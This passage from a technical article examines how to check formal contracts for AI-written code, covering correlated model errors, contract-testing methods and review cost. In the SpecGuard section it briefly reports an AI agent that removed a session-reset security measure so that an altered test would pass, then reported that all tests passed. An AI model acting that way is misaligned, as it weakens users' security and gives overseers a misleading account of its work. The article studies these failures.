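| Wrong programs with a wrong contract | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong programs that verify | 2 | 30 |

Fifteen times as many wrong programs get through in the second case, although each author is as reliable as before, so testing the two authors separately would not reveal the difference. The user may even prefer the second case, because fewer proofs fail.

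Better models also help less when their errors are correlated. If both models halve their error rates, the number of wrong programs falls by three quarters with independent errors, from 2 to 0.5, but only by half with correlated errors, from 30 to 15. The correlated figure assumes that when one model makes an error, the other is still as likely to make one too.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

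Engineers faced this question long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on each output. Some systems used only two programs and stopped when they disagreed. Swedish railways, for instance, switched the signals to red. A contract and a program are a similar pair, since the code isn't delivered if it violates the contract, but a mistake present in both gets through.

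The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs.

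Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the programs failed independently.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities. One concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two can be 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the requirements. A contract author who forgot the same case would have let this error through.

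Algirdas Avizienis, who promoted N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students objected that the experiment's programs were small class assignments written without a prescribed method, and that their own study had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson argued around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence, and noted that the team's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

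The reply is convincing on the main point. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Separate versions can still be useful. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

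In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

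The most common mistake was again in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be much too large. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If one of these models had written the code and another the contract, both might have used the wrong circle, and the proof would then have succeeded.

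Separation still helped somewhat. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that entered the main test failed on any input, so a contract from Codex would probably have exposed the circle mistake. Majority votes among three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for single programs.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models and more choices per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

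Choosing a second model from another company made little difference. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement arises because models are more likely to give certain wrong answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question will match. The correction matters less to a user than to someone studying why models resemble each other, because a shared mistake can get past the verifier whatever its cause.

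Programs show a similar pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they found that 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a bad sign for contracts, which people want partly to cover edge cases that tests miss.

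The results also suggest that using a different model does more to separate the contract from the code than changing the prompt does. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so telling the coding model to "act as a specification expert" is unlikely to produce a separate contract. Most of these models were well behind the best of 2026, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect stronger models to differ more.

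Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured shared mistakes in contracts directly in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. When one model wrote two wrong contracts for the same task, the two were logically equivalent 25% of the time on a set of simple problems and 10% on a harder set. The risk to a user may be higher than these figures, because a contract can accept a wrong program without being wrong in exactly the same way.

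One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1. Of 30 contracts from one model, only five were right and eight also allowed −1 for every list, so the most common contract was a wrong one.

Dai and colleagues tried to make the model approach each task in two different ways. Their system cuts sample contracts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express every sample, but the resulting formulas have different structures. The model then writes the contract in each language, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Equivalent mistakes fell from 25% to 22% on the simple problems and from 10% to 6% on the harder ones. On the harder set, 57% of the accepted contracts passed every check, compared with 43%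 when the system took the most common contract. But the two-language method accepted a contract for only 9% of those tasks, and some mistakes still matched because both languages came from the same samples.

### Clover and its successors

An older approach, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), uses six checks to test whether a routine's code, contract and English description (docstring) agree. In one check, Dafny verifies the code against the contract. In the others, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. For example, GPT-4 writes a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the existing one.

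Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with four faulty variants. With up to ten attempts at each check, it accepted 52 of the correct programs and none of the faulty variants. Writing a fresh contract from the description was enough to reject all 60 variants in which only the contract was too weak. Translating the contract into English and comparing the two descriptions rejected only 13, because GPT-4 often overlooked omissions.

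Every faulty variant left at least one of the three parts unchanged. Sun and colleagues omitted variants that changed all three, reasoning that most would be nonsense or correct versions of some other program. A single misreading, however, produces exactly this kind of variant. Suppose an agent assumes that Find will only ever look for values in the array:

| Part | What the agent writes |
| --- | --- |
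| Description | "Returns the first position of x, which occurs in a" |
| Contract | Find's three clauses, plus `requires x occurs in a` |
| Code | The faulty loop with the test `i < n - 1` |

All six checks can pass if the sample inputs also contain x. Agreement among the three parts is good evidence that they describe the same behaviour, but the user may have wanted something else. Agreement is better evidence of what the user wanted if the description comes from the user, although GPT-4 could still misread it the same way in every check.

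Some later methods check a formal statement by making a round trip. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) turns a text into a formal statement, translates that back into English, formalises the English again, and checks whether the two formal statements are equivalent. But if the first statement leaves out a condition, an accurate translation will leave it out too, and the two statements can still match. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round trips are not always reliable. When Dai and colleagues tested a round-trip method on their harder problems, it accepted contracts for 52% of the tasks, although the model's initial samples included a correct contract for only 13%.

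*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the English translation with the user's request. One model translates the contract without access to the request, so the request can't influence the translation. A second model then compares the two English texts. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the contract specified returning everything except the *last* element. The first model translated the contract accurately, and the second detected the difference.

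On 362 Dafny contracts, this method scored 93.1%, the average of its success rates at accepting correct contracts and rejecting wrong ones. A single model that saw the request and the contract together, with the same advice on what to look for, scored 88.9%. Across four formal languages, letting the translator see the request lowered scores by 0.8 to 3 points. In a variant where the second model also saw the contract, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model. Hiding information may therefore matter less as models get better at reading contracts.

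*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for software tasks whose tests contradict the description. It uses the same model for three agents but restricts what the first can see. That agent writes a formal specification from the description and the code, without access to the tests. The second formalises the tests, and the third tries to prove that the specification and the tests conflict.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8% of the contradictory tasks, while a panel of five judgements from the same model, made with the tests in view, wrongly cleared 40%. SpecGuard's rate was lower largely because it declined to give a verdict in 35% of cases, which the panel never did. The two methods also differ in their use of formal proof, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the tests. It does show that one model can usefully check a task when its roles are given different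 information.

### When the request is unclear

Separate authors can't correct each other if they work from the same incomplete source. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, describes an exercise with six agents (two running Claude Haiku, two Claude Sonnet, one Claude Opus and one GPT-5.5). Each built a rate limiter, which stops clients from making too many requests. A client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a fixed capacity. The limiter allows a request if the balance covers its cost, then subtracts that cost. The instructions did not specify which costs were valid.

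| Cost of the request | What the agents' programs did | What the callers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | All six allowed it | An error |
| −1 | Five allowed it, and four of those raised the balance above capacity | An error |
| 10, with a capacity of 5 | Five told the client when to try again | A permanent refusal |

The agents had followed the text. A balance of 5 covers a cost of −1, and subtracting −1 leaves 6. If one of these agents had written the contract and another the code, the proof would probably have succeeded, and clients could have gained tokens by making requests with negative costs. Five of the six agents ran models from one company, but the sixth, which ran GPT-5.5, also allowed the request with zero cost.

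*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests giving a specification to two independent models and treating any difference in behaviour as a sign of ambiguity. A difference is useful evidence, but agreement is weak evidence that the request is clear. No two of these six programs would have disagreed about allowing a cost of 0. Two programs chosen at random would have disagreed only a third of the time about whether to retry the oversized request.

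Contracts from a single model can also reveal an ambiguity when they disagree. In a task from Dai and colleagues, a program had to decide whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word. The description did not cover the case where the second word is empty. Eight of the ten contracts in one of the two artificial languages required the answer "false" for this case, while all ten in the other required "true". The answer looked settled within each group. Comparing the groups revealed the ambiguity, but someone still had to ask the user which answer was correct.

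For the rate limiter, a single clause requiring an error for any cost of zero or less would have made all six programs fail verification, but nothing in the instructions would have led a second model to write that clause.

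## How can a contract itself be tested?

The ideal test of a contract would compare it with what the user wants, but that exists only in the user's head. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurred more than once. A contract for either reading can be precise and free of contradictions without showing which one the user meant.

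A contract written by an expert could serve as a standard, but experts take time and also make mistakes. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, describe a faulty reference contract in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code. The task is to compute the area of a triangle with base a and height h. In simplified notation, the contract is:

```
ensures  a = 0 ⇒ (result = 0  and  (a ≠ 0 ⇒ 2·result / a = h))
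```

Because of a misplaced parenthesis, the whole requirement applies only when a is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the contract accepts 999 as well as the right answer, 3. The repair is to separate the two conditions:

```
ensures  (a = 0 ⇒ result = 0)  and  (a ≠ 0 ⇒ 2·result / a = h)
```

A reader can easily overlook the parenthesis in the formula, but is much less likely to believe that such a small triangle has an area of 999. People can often judge a single case even when they can't judge the formula, and most methods for testing contracts depend on this.

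### Four kinds of test case

A contract should accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. For each valid input, it should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues test all four in Verus-SpecGym (May 2026), an environment in which agents write contracts for the Rust verifier Verus. One case of each kind is enough to expose the four faulty contracts for leftmost-position search discussed earlier:

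| Test case | Right verdict | A faulty contract that gets it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Accept the input | Requires each element to exceed the one before |
| Input [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | Reject the input | Checks the array's length but not its order |
| Output −1 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24 | Accept the output | Allows only positions in the array |
| Output 3 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Reject the output | Allows any position that holds k |

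The first and last faults are dangerous because they make a contract too weak. The other two make it too strong, which can waste the user's time but does not let a bad program through.

Tests of outputs alone can give a useless contract a perfect score. Nair and colleagues showed this with several contracts for a simple task, which was to take a whole number x and return any larger whole number y. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, they tried two correct outputs, x + 1 and x + 2, and two wrong ones, x and x − 1.

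| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Valid inputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| true | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| true | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The contract in the last row handles every output correctly, but it covers no inputs, so any program meets it. Nair and colleagues wrote these contracts by hand to test their measurements, so the table doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

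### Cases from programming competitions

Wrong outputs are the hardest cases to collect, because the useful ones look almost right. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming competition website. After a program passes the official tests, other competitors can try to make it fail by submitting a difficult input, which Codeforces calls a hack.

Each hack supplies test cases for a contract. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid, the precondition should accept it. Codeforces then runs the attacked program on the valid input, and if the output is wrong, the postcondition should reject it. These wrong outputs come from programs that had already passed the official tests, so they reflect mistakes that people make in practice.

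The benchmark has 581 tasks. On average, each comes with 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect ones. To pass, a contract must accept all the valid inputs and correct outputs and reject all the others.

A contract is a logical statement, not a program, so it can't be run directly on a test case. For each case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the contract accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the contract into ordinary Rust and runs it. For instance, a condition on every position below n becomes a loop over those positions. Agarwal and colleagues had to extend an existing Verus feature to make this compilation work for sets, maps and conditions with several variables.

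The agents had 75 minutes and $2.50 for each task. They could test their contracts on three sample cases, but all three were cases that a contract should accept.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests of what to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5% to 25.5% | 24.8% to 31.8% |

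The two columns differ because of the rejection tests, most of which came from hacks. For GPT-5.3 Codex, about a quarter of the contracts that accepted every correct example also accepted something they should have rejected. A team that tested only with correct examples would have missed these faults.

One task was to split the whole numbers from l to r into pairs that have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's contract required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the contract accepted an attacked program's answer of (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. Another task was to build the best rectangle from a set of sticks, as defined by a formula. The model's contract required a rectangle but not the best one, so a program could have passed verification while returning the first rectangle it found.

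Despite these mistakes, the model could usually solve the problem itself. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex write ordinary Python for 187 of the problems on which its contract had failed, and 153 of the programs (82%) passed the tests. The model was also inconsistent. In three attempts at each task, it wrote a passing contract at least once for 75.6% of tasks, but all three times for only 34.8%. Asking for several contracts can therefore help, provided there are tests to choose between them.

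Another way to test a contract is to have a language model judge it. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts, giving it the problem description and a few test cases. It approved 49 of the 191 contracts (26%) that compiled but had failed a test. It also objected to 26 of the 336 that had passed every test, though some of those objections may have been right, because tests can miss faults in a contract. The experiment covered only one model judging its own work, so other judges might do better or worse.

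Adding more cases of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose a contract accepts 5 of the 55 wrong outputs for a task. Testing it on ten of those outputs, chosen at random, would have a 65% chance of exposing the fault, and testing it on thirty would have a 98% chance. When Agarwal and colleagues did this calculation for the contracts that had failed, most of the benefit came from the first few dozen cases of each kind. If a fault affects none of the available cases, using more of them will not reveal it.

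The models date from early 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher. The larger obstacle to using this method elsewhere is that most software has no crowd of competitors trying to break it.

### Changing correct outputs

Lahiri's method makes wrong outputs from right ones. It starts with a set of tests, each consisting of an input and its correct output. The contract should accept all of these pairs. The method then changes the outputs and counts how many of the changes the contract rejects:

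```
score  =  changed outputs that the contract rejects / all changed outputs
```

Lahiri tried this on Dafny contracts that GPT-4 had written and expert reviewers had graded. One of them was for a routine that returns the elements two arrays have in common. The reviewers had labelled it "strong":

```
ensures  for every x:  x in result ⇒ (x in a and x in b)
ensures  result contains no value twice
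```

The fault is in the arrow. The first clause requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, but it does not require everything in both arrays to be in the result. The repair is to make the implication work in both directions:

```
ensures  for every x:  x in result ⇔ (x in a and x in b)
```

To see how changed outputs expose the fault, take the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], whose common elements are [2, 3]. Here are five possible changes:

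| Changed output | Original contract | Repaired contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 3, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 2] | accepts | accepts |

The original contract catches two of the five changes. It accepts the empty list for any two arrays, so a program that always returns an empty list would verify. The repaired contract catches four. It still accepts [3, 2], which contains the right elements in a different order. This is a fault only if the user cares about the order. Because a task can have several right outputs, Lahiri uses the score to measure quality and does not require it to reach 100%. Each change the contract misses also suggests a concrete question to ask the user.

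In the full evaluation, the method found five problems that the reviewers had missed: three contracts they had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

Lahiri's method doesn't need a program, so a team can test a contract and freeze it before the agent writes any code. This avoids a weakness of the training method by Huang and colleagues, which treats an existing program's mistakes as correct. Someone who knows the right answers still has to supply the tests for Lahiri's method.

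The choice of changes also affects the score. Almost any contract for common elements would reject a list with a million added to every number, but leaving out an element is a more natural mistake. Lahiri argues that the changes should resemble errors that people and AI systems make. One source of such errors is Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of these bugs, including some that an older tool for inferring conditions from program runs had missed.

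### Proving test results from the contract alone

Even if a contract rejects every changed output it is tested on, it can still accept a wrong answer that nobody tried. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (January 2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues avoid this by having the Dafny verifier prove the tests. This works because when Dafny verifies a call to another routine, it uses only that routine's contract and ignores its body. Suppose a test calls a search routine and asserts that the result is 1. Dafny can prove the assertion only if the contract rules out every other result for that input.

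One of their examples is a linear search whose description asks for *an* index where x occurs, or −1 if there is none. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote contracts with different selections of these clauses, where n is the length of the array:

```
ensures  index = -1 ⇒ x does not occur in a        (A)
ensures  index ≥ 0  ⇒ index < n and a[index] = x   (B)
ensures  -1 ≤ index < n                            (C)
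ensures  index ≥ 0  ⇒ x does not occur earlier     (D)
```

The routine's code met all the contracts, so verifying it could not show which one was right. A contract with only A and B is too weak, because it permits any result below −1. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3] and x = 2, it allows −7 as well as 1, so Dafny cannot prove that the result is 1. Adding C rules out these wrong results and gives the right contract.

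Adding D makes the contract too strong, because this description allows any position. Find's contract needs such a clause because Find must return the first position. Ordinary assertions don't reveal the problem. If x is 3, the test requires the result to be 0 or 3, and a contract that allows only 0 passes. Faria and colleagues therefore add tests that *should* fail, such as the assertion that the result is 0. If Dafny proves that assertion, the contract has ruled out an answer the user would accept.

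Preconditions can be tested the same way. A test can call binary search on the unsorted array [2, 1], and Dafny should reject the call. If Dafny accepts it, the contract doesn't require a sorted array.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 received 110 Dafny programs with descriptions and tests but no contracts. The models had to add the contracts and everything else needed to prove both the code and the test assertions. Working in parallel and using the verifier's error messages, they succeeded on 108 programs within eight attempts. Faria and colleagues then compared one contract for each of the 110 programs with an expert's version and found 106 logically equivalent.

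The other four were all too strong. One required the first occurrence where any would do, and three left out a precondition given in the description. The tests that should fail caught all four, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them. The ordinary assertions also caught contracts that were too weak. In seven of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, the code met its contract, but the contract was too weak to prove the test results. The verifier would have accepted all seven without the assertions.

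These results are for short, mostly textbook routines, with tests that the researchers had prepared. An agent that misread the task could repeat the mistake in its tests. An assertion may also fail even though it is true, because the verifier sometimes needs a hint to prove it. Dafny, for example, needed a line stating that 2 · 2 = 4 to prove that 4 is a perfect square. More than half of the programs required hints.

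### Proofs that a contract is impossible

Some faults in a contract can be found without knowing the right answers. For example, if two clauses contradict each other, no program can satisfy both. Ye and colleagues checked for such faults while preparing Vero, their benchmark of 43 repositories. They let agents submit, in place of a solution, a proof that the reference code breaks a specification, that no code could satisfy a particular specification, or that several specifications can each be satisfied alone but not together.

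The clearest contradiction was between two specifications for a function that decodes characters of Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One required the function to accept "=", which Base64 uses as padding. The other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65), which includes "=" (61). Human reviewers had missed the contradiction. GPT-5.5 proved it, and Ye and colleagues changed the second specification to exempt "=".

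The audit found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33, the Codex agent found 30, and 25 were found by both. Ye and colleagues checked each finding by hand and repaired the specification. One specification compared two counts that could become too large for a 64-bit number. Its first proposed repair was still false for very long inputs, which the second agent noticed. Ye and colleagues then proved that the reference code met the repaired versions of this specification and the six others in its group.

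Biyani and Dvijotham use proofs of this kind in SpecGuard, their system for finding tasks whose tests contradict the description. Such contradictions can have serious consequences, because an agent may do whatever makes the tests pass. In one case, a task required resetting a user's session identifier as a security measure, but someone had altered a test to conflict with this requirement. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

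SpecGuard formalises the description and the tests separately. The specification it writes from the description is a function that computes the required output for any input. If a test's expected output differs from the function's, any program that meets the specification must fail that test. Lean can check this by computing the function's output for the test's input and comparing it with the expected output. A mismatch proves that no program can satisfy both formalisations.

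Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 software tasks to contradict the descriptions. Their system proved the most conflicts with GPT-5.6 Sol, 51.1%, and detected the most with Claude Fable 5, 72.8%. For some of Claude Fable 5's detections, there was no proof, only a disagreement found by running the specification. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system also reported conflicts in 6.0% of the unaltered tasks. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, the system proved eight, detected one more without a proof, missed one and gave no verdict on twelve.

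A proof of conflict is only as reliable as the two formalisations it relies on. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 successful proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. Anyone can recheck a proof without trusting the model, but deciding whether it is about the right behaviour still requires judgement.

### Why contradictions reveal only some omissions

A search for contradictions can't find a missing postcondition, because deleting a postcondition can remove a contradiction but never create one. If a program meets all three clauses of Find, it still meets the first two after someone deletes clause 3, so the contract can still be satisfied. The contract that accepts an empty list of common elements has no contradiction either, since a very simple program meets it.

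Missing preconditions are different, because leaving one out makes the contract stricter. In one of Vero's repositories, a specification said that combining two rows of bits gives a row as long as the first. The reference code doesn't do this when the second row is shorter, because it stops at the end of the shorter row. The specification needed a precondition that both rows have the same length. Missing conditions of this kind accounted for 17 of the 38 faults in the audit, so the audit does find omissions, but only those that make the contract too strong.

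SpecGuard has the same limit when a description leaves something out. In 51 of the 349 altered tasks, the test checked behaviour the description never mentioned. Such a test contradicts nothing in the description, so Biyani and Dvijotham count "inconclusive" as the right verdict. SpecGuard still proved a conflict in 32% of its runs on these tests. The agent writing the specification had probably filled the gap with an assumption, perhaps from the existing code.

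Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot show that a specification is correct or complete, and they also had people review all the specifications. A contract that passes such an audit may still require almost nothing, which is the more dangerous fault when an agent writes the code.

### Asking about the cases that matter

All the methods that can find a missing postcondition need someone to say which outputs are right. The user can do this but has limited patience, so the questions should be about cases where the answer makes a difference. To find such cases, *TiCoder*, a system Lahiri helped develop, has a language model write several candidate programs and tests from the user's request. It runs the programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards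 the programs that conflict with the answer.

In Lahiri's example, the request is again to find the elements that two lists share:

| Proposed test | User's answer |
| --- | --- |
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3] | Yes |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2] | No |

A program that keeps repeated elements and one that removes them would both pass the first test. The second test separates them, and the user's answer shows that the result should not contain repeats. The user didn't have to read any code or write a formula.

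The user's answers can also test a contract, which must accept any output the user has approved and reject any output the user has refused. The contract that experts labelled "strong" would pass both tests because it forbids repeats. A question about whether the result could be empty would have exposed its fault, but TiCoder would generate that question only if one of the candidate programs returned an empty list.

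In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred working with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and it measured how well people judged programs, so it is only indirect evidence about contracts.

Lahiri points out that sampling enough different programs takes a lot of computation for larger tasks. A more basic weakness is that TiCoder generates no question about a mistake that all the candidates make. For example, comparing the six programs in the earlier rate-limiter exercise would have prompted a question about requests with a cost of −1, but not about those with a cost of 0.

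## Is a contract easier for a person to review than the code?

The answer depends mostly on the kind of software. A contract for sorting takes two lines, however complicated the sorting code is. A contract for a tax calculation can be as long as the calculation, and nobody has a complete one for a web browser like Chrome. Since the 1970s, people have disagreed about which of these cases is typical.

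### How long contracts are

The two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used for training have contracts of very different lengths:

| Median per contract | DafnyBench | SWE-Proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | 16 | 117 |
| Preconditions | 1 | 4 |
| Postconditions | 2 | 8 |

DafnyBench consists of textbook algorithms, data structures and small libraries, while SWE-Proof models fixes to real Python projects. Each line of a SWE-Proof contract also takes more effort to read, because the contracts use each project's own concepts instead of textbook ones such as "sorted" and often cover several functions that work together. The proposal that engineers read contracts instead of code was based on contracts of about 25 lines. A 117-line contract may well be longer than the fix it describes, since many such fixes change only a few lines.

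Sorting is close to the ideal case:

```
Sort(a) returns b
    ensures  b is in ascending order
    ensures  b has the same values as a, each the same number of times
```

These two clauses fit every sorting algorithm, so a reviewer can ignore how the code works but does have to notice if a clause is missing. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) shows that with only the first clause, Dafny accepts a routine that always returns an empty list. Leaving out the second clause is an easy mistake to make. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) recommends testing general properties on random inputs, but its sorting example checks only the order, so the empty list would pass there too.

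Some contracts are short because they leave a lot out. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment in which an AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, the language de Moura created. The agent proved a theorem that in simplified form reads:

```
for all data smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
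```

Almost anyone can understand the theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and it rules out any loss of data. But two routines that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files. The evidence that the new version behaves like zlib comes from the library's existing tests, which it passed.

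For a tax rule, a complete contract saves the reviewer nothing. Here is an invented one:

```
Tax(income) returns t
    ensures  income ≤ 10,000            ⇒  t = 0
    ensures  10,000 < income ≤ 40,000   ⇒  t = 0.2 · (income - 10,000)
    ensures  income > 40,000            ⇒  t = 6,000 + 0.4 · (income - 40,000)
```

The code would contain the same three cases, written with "if". Checking this contract against the tax law takes the same work as checking the code, and the proof adds very little. According to *A benchmark for vericoding*, some contracts in existing collections also just repeat an implementation. Real rules can be far longer. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions that the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

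A shorter contract could state only a general property, such as that the tax never falls when income rises. This would catch someone typing 600 instead of 6,000, because the tax would drop sharply just above an income of 40,000. It would miss a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and a complete contract for this kind of software can't be short.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the contract for a fast one. This helps when a simpler program exists, such as the exhaustive search for assigning jobs to workers, which was less than half as long as the fast version. It doesn't help with the tax rule, because the obvious program is already the final one.

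Reviewers can also save work by reading one condition on the data instead of many on the functions. Lahiri reports that a well-chosen class invariant, a condition that every operation on a data structure must preserve, can replace hundreds of function contracts. For a sorted-list library, the invariant would be that the list is always in ascending order. The functions still need some conditions of their own, since an "insert" that does nothing also keeps the list sorted.

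User interfaces are even harder to specify. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in production systems. Philipp proved that an input form in the chat client was free of run-time errors, but notes that no proof obligation covers whether an interface is smooth or looks acceptable.

### What supervision costs

Philipp also reports that two encryption schemes (ML-KEM and FrodoKEM) and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in model fees. Philipp estimates that verifying comparable software by hand would take 20 to 40 times as much human effort.

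That ratio comes from a single comparison. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, which gives a ratio of 40. Philipp lowers this to 20 to account for time spent on review and the agent's instruction file, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". An experienced developer might have been much faster, and neither version was proved to give correct results.

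The comparison is also with writing code and proofs by hand, not with reading the agent's code, so it shows that agents made verification less work, but not that contracts are less work to review than code. A person who reads only the contracts can also miss faults that are visible only in the code. For example, the agent copied the FrodoKEM logic for each size of the scheme instead of writing it once, and some comments didn't match the code. Both faults make later changes riskier.

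### The case for formal contracts

In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, because the main obstacle has been the effort of writing proofs. In 2009, the operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. If agents write the proofs, their length matters much less, since a small program checks them and nobody has to read them. Kleppmann adds that people who generate code with AI and then review it carefully by hand save little time overall.

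Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, uses a calculation that goes back to Dijkstra to argue that an AI that is nearly always right is not good enough for large systems. If a system has 1,000 modules and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole system has only a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 modules, the chance is below 1%. Meyer makes an exception for casual software such as demos, where a crash does little harm.

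These supporters disagree about how hard contracts are to write, partly because they compare them with different things:

| Source | Writing a contract, compared with | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kleppmann | writing the proof by hand | vastly easier |
| De Moura | writing the optimised code | easier |
| Meyer | writing the program | as hard, in a different way |
| Livshits | writing a complex real-world application | often harder and longer |

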